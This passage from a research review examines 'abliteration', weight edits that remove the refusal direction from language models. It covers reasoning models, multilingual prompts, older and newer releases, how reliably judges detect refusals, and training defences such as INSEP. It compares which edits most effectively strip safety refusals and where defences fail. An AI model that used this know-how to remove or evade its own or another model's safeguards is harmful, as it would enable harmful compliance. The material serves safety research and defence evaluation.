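Reblitz-Richardson also shows that a limited intervention on a running model can be a poor guide to the effect of a weight edit. In OLMo-3-7B-Instruct, a chat model, editing the weights of one layer reduced the refusal rate on a test set from 57.5% to zero. Projecting the same direction out of one layer's output while the model ran changed the outcome for 50 of 100 requests, but 33 of those changed from compliance to refusal and only 17 from refusal to compliance. Most experiments on reasoning models intervene on running models, so those confined to one layer are weak evidence about what a saved edit would do.

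### The cost to reasoning ability

Yamaguchi and colleagues measured side effects on three difficult benchmarks: AIME 2025 (a mathematics competition for US high-school students), GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science questions) and BBEH Mini (reasoning puzzles). They compared each of the four models with and without the reasoning direction. Performance fell in 10 of the 12 comparisons, typically by 5% to 30% of the original score. They did not report the same tests for the prompt direction, which damaged GPT-OSS-20B's harmful responses, so it is unclear whether it also damages the model's answers to ordinary problems.

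They take these losses as a sign that refusal is more entangled with general ability in reasoning models than in chat models. The military results suggest a different reading. At the setting where the model answered 69.5% of the veterans' questions, FitzGerald and colleagues' edit reduced general benchmark scores by 2.3% on average and military task scores by 2.0%. At the setting where it answered 93.1%, the losses were 5.6% and 14.3%. The abliterated Gemma 3 12B, which does not write a separate chain of thought, lost 12.3% on the same general benchmarks. It lost 27.8% on GPQA Diamond, compared with 11.8% for EdgeRunner at the 93.1% setting.

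So a chat model can lose more from the edit than a reasoning model, and how researchers make the edit may matter more than whether the model reasons. FitzGerald and colleagues' tool searched for edits that removed refusals while changing little else, whereas Yamaguchi and colleagues removed the whole direction from every layer. Removing the reasoning direction may also remove more besides refusals, because an average over thousands of tokens of reasoning could include features of how the model reasons about hard or sensitive subjects in general.

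Long reasoning gives small errors more chances to matter. If an edit adds a 0.2% chance of an uncorrected mistake at each step, a 10-step answer avoids such mistakes 98% of the time, but a 100-step chain does so only 82% of the time. FitzGerald and colleagues read problems that the original model had solved and a heavily edited one had not. The chains were as long as before, but the reasoning was wrong more often, which is compatible with accumulated errors. On GSM8K's grade-school problems, which need only a few steps, none of their edits had a significant effect. But scores on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, fell by 13.0% at the milder setting. Its questions don't need long chains, so accumulated errors cannot be the whole explanation.

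### Refusals that return late in the reasoning

An edited model might start reasoning toward compliance and still reach a refusal several paragraphs later. Researchers have not measured how often this happens. Yamaguchi and colleagues could have, since they resampled reasoning chains sentence by sentence, but they report that experiment only for unedited models.

The few printed chains from edited models include legal and ethical concerns, sometimes repeated, followed by a reason to continue, such as a possible fictional or research purpose. In one chain, Qwen3-8B considers replying that the request is illegal and inadvisable, then settles on an answer with disclaimers. Both distilled DeepSeek models begin their final answers with a paragraph that reads like a refusal, then comply. This fits Zhao, Huang and colleagues' finding that models represent harmfulness separately from refusal, since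 the edited models still recognise the harm but no longer refuse because of it. Because the examples illustrate successful ablations, they can't show how often such concerns end in refusal.

If a fully refusing chain did reappear, it would probably affect the answer. In Yang, Meier and colleagues' experiment, the model refused about 60% of requests when it had to answer from its original reasoning, even under steering. In some of the refusals that survive ablation, the chain could have drifted back to refusal and its text could then have led the model to refuse in its answer. Reading the chains behind the failures on Qwen3-8B and GPT-OSS-20B would be an easy way to check.

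Common ways of testing edits could easily miss late refusals. The tool that Young used guides its search by looking for stock refusal phrases in the first 100 tokens of a response. If a model is reasoning, all 100 tokens may belong to the chain of thought, and the opening of that chain reveals little about whether the model will refuse. Yang, Yu and colleagues found that as the distilled Llama model began to reason, its late layers promoted openers like "Okay" and suppressed refusal words whether or not the model eventually refused.

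### Reasoning in other languages

The ablation experiments on reasoning models used English prompts. There appears to be no published test of whether such an edit removes refusals when the prompt, the reasoning or both are in another language.

Results from Sarvam-30B give some reason to expect that the edit would remove refusals reached during reasoning. *Decided Upstream, Written Late* reports that when the model received prompts in Hindi, Bengali, Punjabi, Tamil or Malayalam, 90% to 95% of the characters in its reasoning were ASCII, the basic set used for English. That count would include Hindi spelled in Latin letters, but by the middle of the network the model's activations also favoured English words typical of safety refusals. If a model reasons in English whatever language the user writes in, an edit derived from English text would act mostly on English reasoning.

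The geometry also seems to favour the edit. In Sarvam-30B, the difference in means between harmful and harmless prompts in English had a cosine of about 0.90 with the same difference computed in each Indian language, so ablating the English direction would leave about 19% of the squared length of each of the others. In the steering experiment, adding this direction restored refusal, while adding a direction taken from the point where the model writes its refusal had almost no effect. These results don't show what removing the direction would do.

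*A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* cites tests in which attacks on DeepSeek-R1 succeeded more often in English than in Chinese. If R1's distilled versions share that pattern, they refuse more in Chinese, and Chinese prompts would test the edit more severely than the English ones researchers have used. Such a test should vary the languages of the prompt and the reasoning separately, because the reasoning text can affect refusal even after the intervention on the activations has stopped.

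## Whether newer models, defences and better judges change the answer

Many of the experiments on languages and reasoning used models from 2024 and 2025. Developers may have since made refusal harder to remove, intentionally or not. The results also depend on how researchers count refusals, and an edit can stop a model from refusing without making its answers useful.

### Older and newer releases compared

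The developer of Arbitrary-Rank Ablation (ARA), an optimisation-based edit, reported in 2026 that standard abliteration works easily on older models but tends to be "woefully inadequate" on the latest ones. Young tested this on five pairs of models, each an older and a newer release from the same family. Every edit had the same search budget and the same limit on how much it could change the model's behaviour on harmless prompts. Young then used WildGuard to count refusals on 972 held-out harmful prompts. The table gives refusal rates, with changes from the older to the newer model in percentage points. The direction-based column averages three or four edits.

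| Pair | Unedited: older, newer | Change after direction-based edits | Change after ARA | Lowest rate after any edit: older, newer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-32B, Qwen3.8-27B | 76.8%, 89.9% | +10.7 | +34.4 | 3.9%, 14.0% |
| Gemma-2-27B, Gemma-4-31B | 88.3%, 89.3% | +4.7 | −26.0 | 26.6%, 0.6% |
| OLMo-2-32B, Olmo-3.1-32B | 83.2%, 84.1% | +36.9 | −2.5 | 3.6%, 10.8% |
| Mistral-Small-2409, Mistral-Small-3.2 | 55.7%, 73.6% | −1.2 | −0.7 | 3.7%, 4.0% |
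| Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3.5-4B | 72.1%, 88.5% | +17.3 | +14.2 | 4.7%, 18.0% |

Only the OLMo pair clearly fits the developer's account. Its two models refused about equally often before editing, and direction-based edits, but not ARA, left far more refusal in the newer one. On the larger Qwen pair, ARA's effectiveness fell more from the older model to the newer one than that of the direction-based edits. Before any edit, the newer small Qwen model refused 16.4 points more than its predecessor, which could account for most of the increase after editing.

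The results also depend heavily on chance. When Young repeated the searches on the small pair with a different random seed, refusal rates moved by a median of 9.4 points and by as much as 25.2, and the 14.2-point change after ARA disappeared. The larger models had only one search per edit. If their results vary as much, a difference must exceed about 26 points to be distinguishable from chance, and only 5 of the 16 comparisons showed one that large. The choice of prompts matters too. Gemma's increase in refusals after direction-based edits came entirely from 200 requests for malicious code, where refusal rose by 49.3 points, while it fell by 6.8 points on the other 772 prompts.

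For a developer deciding whether to publish a model, the last column is probably the most useful, because anyone with the weights can try several edits and keep the best. By that measure, four of the newer models were harder to edit, by 0.3 to 13.3 points, and Gemma-4-31B was much easier. Even these figures overstate the protection. Young also tested edited models that other people had published. One copy of Qwen3.8-27B refused 1.4% of the prompts and one of Olmo-3.1-32B refused 0.7%, and both had average capability scores within a point of the originals. Four of the five newer models therefore had at least one edit that brought refusal down to 4% or less.

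Young ran every test with reasoning off and with text prompts, although four of the newer models accept images. The four public prompt sets are in English. The study therefore extends the evidence to newer models only in the setting where it was already strongest. A newer model could lose its refusals of English text as easily as its predecessor but still keep more of them when it is prompted in Thai, shown photographs or allowed to reason at length.

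### One direction or several

If newer models resist the edit, one possible reason is that they spread refusal over more directions. Researchers already disagree about how many directions older models use.

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, looked for refusal directions by optimisation instead of averaging. They started from a random vector and adjusted it until ablating it made the model answer harmful requests, adding it made the model refuse harmless ones, and ablating it left harmless answers unchanged. The resulting direction removed refusal about as well as the difference in means and lowered TruthfulQA scores about 40% less. The difference in means is therefore not the only direction that controls refusal.

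They then looked for whole regions of such directions. Take *n* vectors b₁ to bₙ of length one, all at right angles, and form every combination

r = λ₁b₁ + … + λₙbₙ, with no λ below zero and at least one above it.

These combinations form a cone. Wollschläger and colleagues adjusted the vectors so that every direction in the cone controlled refusal, and found cones with more than one dimension. They also found refusal directions that are independent in a stricter sense than being perpendicular, because ablating one of two perpendicular directions can still change what later layers write along the other.

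The search looked for directions that each stop refusal when ablated *alone*, so removing one can be enough even if the model has several. Suppose a model refuses only when two signals both exceed 1. Removing either signal makes it comply. If it refused when either signal exceeded 1, an edit would have to remove both. The cones are evidence for the first arrangement, where having several directions gives an editor more ways to succeed.

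*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* compares 11 kinds of refusal, from refusals of hate speech to refusals of questions too vague to answer, in three chat models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. The directions for these kinds of refusal typically had pairwise cosines of 0.4 to 0.6, and a few pairs were close to perpendicular. Adding any of the directions made the models refuse more of both the harmful and the harmless prompts, which the researchers interpret as a single control shared by all the directions. But at the strengths used for the main results, most of the directions made the models refuse nearly everything, so the comparison could hardly have shown a difference between them.

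Ablation separated the directions much better. The table shows the share of refused prompts that each model stopped refusing.

| Source of the ablated direction | Qwen-7B-Chat | Llama 3 8B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| One category (range over 11) | 0.9–73.5% | 14.1–39.1% | 0.0–14.1% |
| All 11 categories mixed | 87.1% | 69.5% | 81.1% |

A shared core would explain why the mixed direction works so much better. As with the languages, suppose each category's estimate is a common direction plus an unrelated deviation, so that ablating one estimate leaves 1 − c of the common direction, where *c* is the cosine between any two estimates. Averaging *n* estimates cancels much of the deviations, and ablating the average leaves only

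1 − c / (c + (1 − c)/n).

With c = 0.5, a single estimate leaves 50% and an average of 11 leaves about 8%.

The comparison somewhat favours the mixed direction, because the test prompts appear to cover the same categories as the prompts used to estimate it. The single-category results are also surprisingly weak. The direction from general safety prompts removed only 14.1% of refusals on Llama 3 8B, where Arditi and colleagues' direction removed nearly all refusals of harmful requests. The test prompts probably included many refusals unrelated to safety. Some of the directions may also have been poor estimates, because each came from only 32 prompts of each type.

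These views lead to different predictions about a new language or type of input. If a model has one refusal direction, any good estimate of it should work everywhere, and failures should come from bad estimates or from prompts that barely activate refusal. If a model has refusal directions that share a core but differ in ways that matter, an English estimate should remove some refusals in the new setting and miss others, and an estimate pooled from several settings should do better. Aziz and colleagues' pooled direction beat the English one on two of three models, but pooling would also help if there were only one direction and the differences between estimates were noise.

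To tell these apart, researchers need to know whether the deviations affect refusal. They seem to affect it for vague or unanswerable requests, since the models still refused roughly 30% to 50% of these after researchers ablated a safety direction. The deviations seem not to affect refusal for speech, where Foo and Lee's text direction worked almost as well as the speech direction even though the two are not parallel.

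The cones support a less definite prediction. Two directions that both control refusal of English text might have different effects on Korean prompts or photographs if those inputs activate only one of the directions. Nobody appears to have tested this by ablating the directions in a cone one at a time on translated prompts or harmful images.

Young's results suggest that the number of directions an edit removes matters less than how it estimates and removes them. A four-direction edit left less refusal than a plain difference-in-means edit on all ten models, but a more refined single-direction edit beat the four-direction edit on seven of them. Young adapted the four-direction method and warns that the adapted version may understate how well the original works. Olmo-3.1-32B was the clearest exception, refusing 65.0% of prompts after the refined single-direction edit and 41.7% after the four-direction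 edit. Its refusals may depend on more than one direction, but Young did not measure this.

### How well judges recognise refusals

All these percentages depend on a judge. Researchers often measure agreement between a judge and human labels with Cohen's kappa:

κ = (p − e) / (1 − e),

where *p* is the share of responses on which the two agree and *e* is the share on which they would agree by chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no better than chance. Young cites results from the benchmark SORRY-Bench, in which κ was 0.37 for keyword matching, 0.61 for WildGuard and about 0.81 for language models fine-tuned as judges.

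Yang, Meier and colleagues checked their safety classifier against 50 hand-labelled responses. The classifier agreed with 86% of the labels, and phrase matching with only 68%. Their accuracy figures imply that half of the responses were refusals, so chance agreement was 50%, and κ works out at 0.72 for the classifier and 0.36 for phrase matching. Both κ values are close to the SORRY-Bench figures, though the sample was small.

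Phrase matching never mistook compliance for refusal, but it caught only 9 of the 25 refusals. At that rate, a reasoning model that still refused 40% of harmful prompts after an edit would appear to refuse 14%. The classifier missed some refusals and also mistook some compliance for refusal. For the same model, these errors would nearly cancel out, giving 41%. But if a more successful edit cut the true refusal rate to 5%, they would not cancel out, and the measured rate would be about 16%.

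Keyword matching erred in no consistent direction relative to WildGuard on the chat-style responses in Young's study. The two methods gave almost the same average refusal rate across 42 edited models when keyword matching used only the first 100 tokens of each response, but their rates differed by 7 points on a typical model. When keyword matching used the full response, its refusal rate was 8.4 points higher than WildGuard's. Edited models often add warnings late in a long answer, and keyword matching counts these as refusals even though the model has complied. A correction that suited one kind of model would therefore make the results worse for another.

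Editing also lowered the agreement between the two measures, from a κ of 0.73 on the unedited models to 0.39 on the edited ones. WildGuard and a second language-model judge had a κ of 0.82 on the edited models, but they might share the same mistakes, and Young had no human labels to check them against. Errors of this size hardly matter when refusal falls from 90% to 5%, but they are as large as several of the differences between older and newer releases.

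### Complying without helping

A second classifier judged that 75.1% of the responses from Young's larger edited models that WildGuard did not label as refusals were harmful. This percentage is weak evidence of how useful the answers were, because a classifier can usually detect whether a response goes along with a harmful request, but not whether following the response would work.

Tasks with checkable answers give a better idea of what edited models can do. Young cites an experiment by David and Gervais in which removing one direction raised unsafe compliance from 0.10 to 0.47 but raised the score on security tasks only from 0.46 to 0.50. Young also cites a study by Carleo and colleagues in which edited coding models agreed to insert vulnerabilities into programs, but their success rate depended on their size.

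Bypassing a model's refusals can also make it less competent. Nikolić and colleagues tested models that had learned to refuse harmless topics and found that jailbreaks reduced accuracy by up to 92%. That is a worst case, and jailbreaks include many methods besides weight edits. The average capability scores of Young's 42 edited models changed by between −4.2 and +0.9 points. Those benchmarks test ordinary tasks, though, and an edit could preserve a model's mathematical ability but still make it give confused answers to requests it used to refuse.

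The distinction between complying and answering well probably matters most in languages where models refuse least. Ablating the English refusal direction removed most of the few refusals in Bashkir, but a model that knows little Bashkir may have given poor answers before and after the edit. The multilingual studies mostly measured whether models complied, so a high compliance rate in such a language is weak evidence of danger.

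### Training refusal to survive an edit

Developers can also train a model to withstand abliteration before they publish it. Abu Shairah, Hammoud and colleagues (2025), in *An Embarrassingly Simple Defense Against LLM Abliteration Attacks*, did this by changing how models word their refusals, because they suspected that short, formulaic refusals concentrate the refusal signal in one direction. They fine-tuned three models on 4,289 harmful prompts paired with longer responses that give a neutral overview of the topic, then an explicit refusal, then an ethical reason. They added 5,711 ordinary instructions to preserve other abilities, then abliterated both the original and the retrained models.

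| Model | Original refusal rate after the edit | Retrained refusal rate after the edit | Retrained MMLU: before, after the edit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 20.7% | 92.7% | 46.4%, 41.8% |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 15.1% | 90.9% | 65.0%, 64.5% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 13.6% | 96.7% | 59.6%, 54.4% |

Retraining alone lowered MMLU scores by at most 1.3 points. The larger losses appeared only after the edit, so they affect the person who makes the edit.

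Abu Shairah and colleagues conclude that longer refusals spread the refusal signal over many dimensions. Their measurements fit this, since the edit reduced the distance between the average activations for harmful and harmless prompts by 37.8% in the original Qwen2.5-1.5B but only 13.4% in the retrained one. Timing could also matter, because the retrained model writes an overview before it refuses, much as a reasoning model writes its chain of thought. An edit based on the end of the prompt may miss whatever produces a refusal several sentences later. Estimating the direction from activations during the overview would test this.

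The refusal rates may be slightly too high, because the judge sorted responses into safe and unsafe and could count a bland overview with no refusal after it as a refusal. A second classifier gave a refusal rate of 89.3% on Qwen2.5-1.5B instead of 96.7%, still far above the original model's rate.

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, trained models to refuse while part of the refusal direction was missing. During fine-tuning, their method replaces the activation h at layer *l* and token *t* with

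h' = h − Q(l) M(l,t) r(r·h),

where Q and M are each randomly set to 0 or 1. The direction disappears only where both equal 1, and the model has to learn to refuse anyway. Some training examples also begin with the opening of a harmful answer, so that the model learns to turn back after starting to comply. Across four model families and six types of attack, including ablation of the refusal direction, the method reduced attack success by about 95%.

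This training removes the direction in random places, while a complete weight edit removes it everywhere. A model could satisfy the training objective by having untouched layers write the direction again, which would not be possible after a complete edit. The reported resistance to ablation suggests that models learn more than this workaround. Xie and colleagues also used one fixed direction throughout training because recomputed directions proved unstable, but an attacker can estimate a new direction from the finished model.

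Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*, instead tried to make the direction hard to estimate. They measured how well it separates harmful from harmless prompts:

d = (difference between the two mean positions along r)² / (sum of the two variances).

If harmful prompts average 8 and harmless ones 2, each with a variance of 1, then d = 36 / 2 = 18. If training moves the averages to 5.5 and 4.5 and raises each variance to 4, d falls to 1 / 8, or about 0.13. The INSEP method lowers d during fine-tuning while training the model to keep its original refusals and ordinary answers, so that refusal has to rely on something other than position along r.

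They compared INSEP with six published defences on eight models with 1 to 14 billion parameters. The table gives some of the results for Qwen2.5-7B. Harm is a classifier's score from 0 to 1, measured after ablation, and directness is the share of responses that address the question. ReFAT and ART train the model to keep refusing after ablation, while AMRA disguises the refusal signal.

| Defence | Harm after ablation | Coherent responses | Directness | Harmless prompts refused |
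|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.801 | 99.0% | 98.7% | 5.1% |
| INSEP | 0.052 | 100.0% | 99.5% | 6.4% |
| AMRA | 0.041 | 53.8% | 52.7% | 33.0% |
| ART | 0.160 | 97.8% | 96.6% | 5.8% |
| ReFAT | 0.734 | 98.7% | 98.8% | 3.9% |

AMRA would rank first on harm alone, but nearly half of its responses were incoherent. Judges that check only for harmful compliance, like those that check only for refusals, can therefore score an edit highly even when it makes the model's answers useless.

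ReFAT hardly protected this model, although Young cites its developers' finding that it cut the success rate of ablation from 53% to 10% on Llama 3 8B. The defence may not transfer to other models. It may also need different settings, since Brugere and colleagues retrained every competing method with its published defaults. They did not test the defences proposed by Abu Shairah and colleagues or by Xie and colleagues, which still lack this kind of comparison.

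INSEP had the best overall score, averaged over attacks, on all eight models. But its developers ran these tests, and the attacks estimated their directions from prompts that largely overlap INSEP's training data. The attacks also did not include ARA, which does not depend on an estimated direction. None of the seven defences gave meaningful protection against further training on harmful examples. After 100 steps of this training, Llama-3.2-1B's harm score was 0.717 with INSEP and 0.727 with no defence. INSEP could therefore stop someone who runs a standard abliteration tool, but not someone willing to train the model briefly.

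### Defences beyond English text

Abu Shairah and colleagues tested their defence on text prompts and used a set of ordinary English instructions in training. Brugere and colleagues translated prompts into Chinese, Arabic and Japanese, but only to get new English wordings by translating them back. They also list how the developers of eight earlier defences tested them. The only multilingual test on the list is for circuit breakers, a method that redirects a model's internal representations of harmful content, and its developers did not test it against ablation. The list includes no image tests, though it may be incomplete. Qwen3-14B, one of the models defended with INSEP, can answer with or without reasoning first, but the main results do not separate the two modes.

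A defence trained in English may protect other languages only partly, just as NASK's retraining on English refusals left its larger model much less safe in Slovenian than in English. A model defended in the same way might keep its English refusals after an edit but lose many of its Slovenian ones.

INSEP makes harmful and harmless prompts overlap along the refusal direction, but Brugere and colleagues expect this to hold only for prompts similar enough to the training data. If harmful and harmless prompts in German still separate, a direction estimated from them might remove refusal in German, and perhaps in English too, because safety-aligned languages seem to share much of the direction. Developers could check for this before release by measuring d in each language and for harmful and harmless images. This requires only the model's activations and a set of prompts, although a low d would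 not rule out an edit that works some other way.
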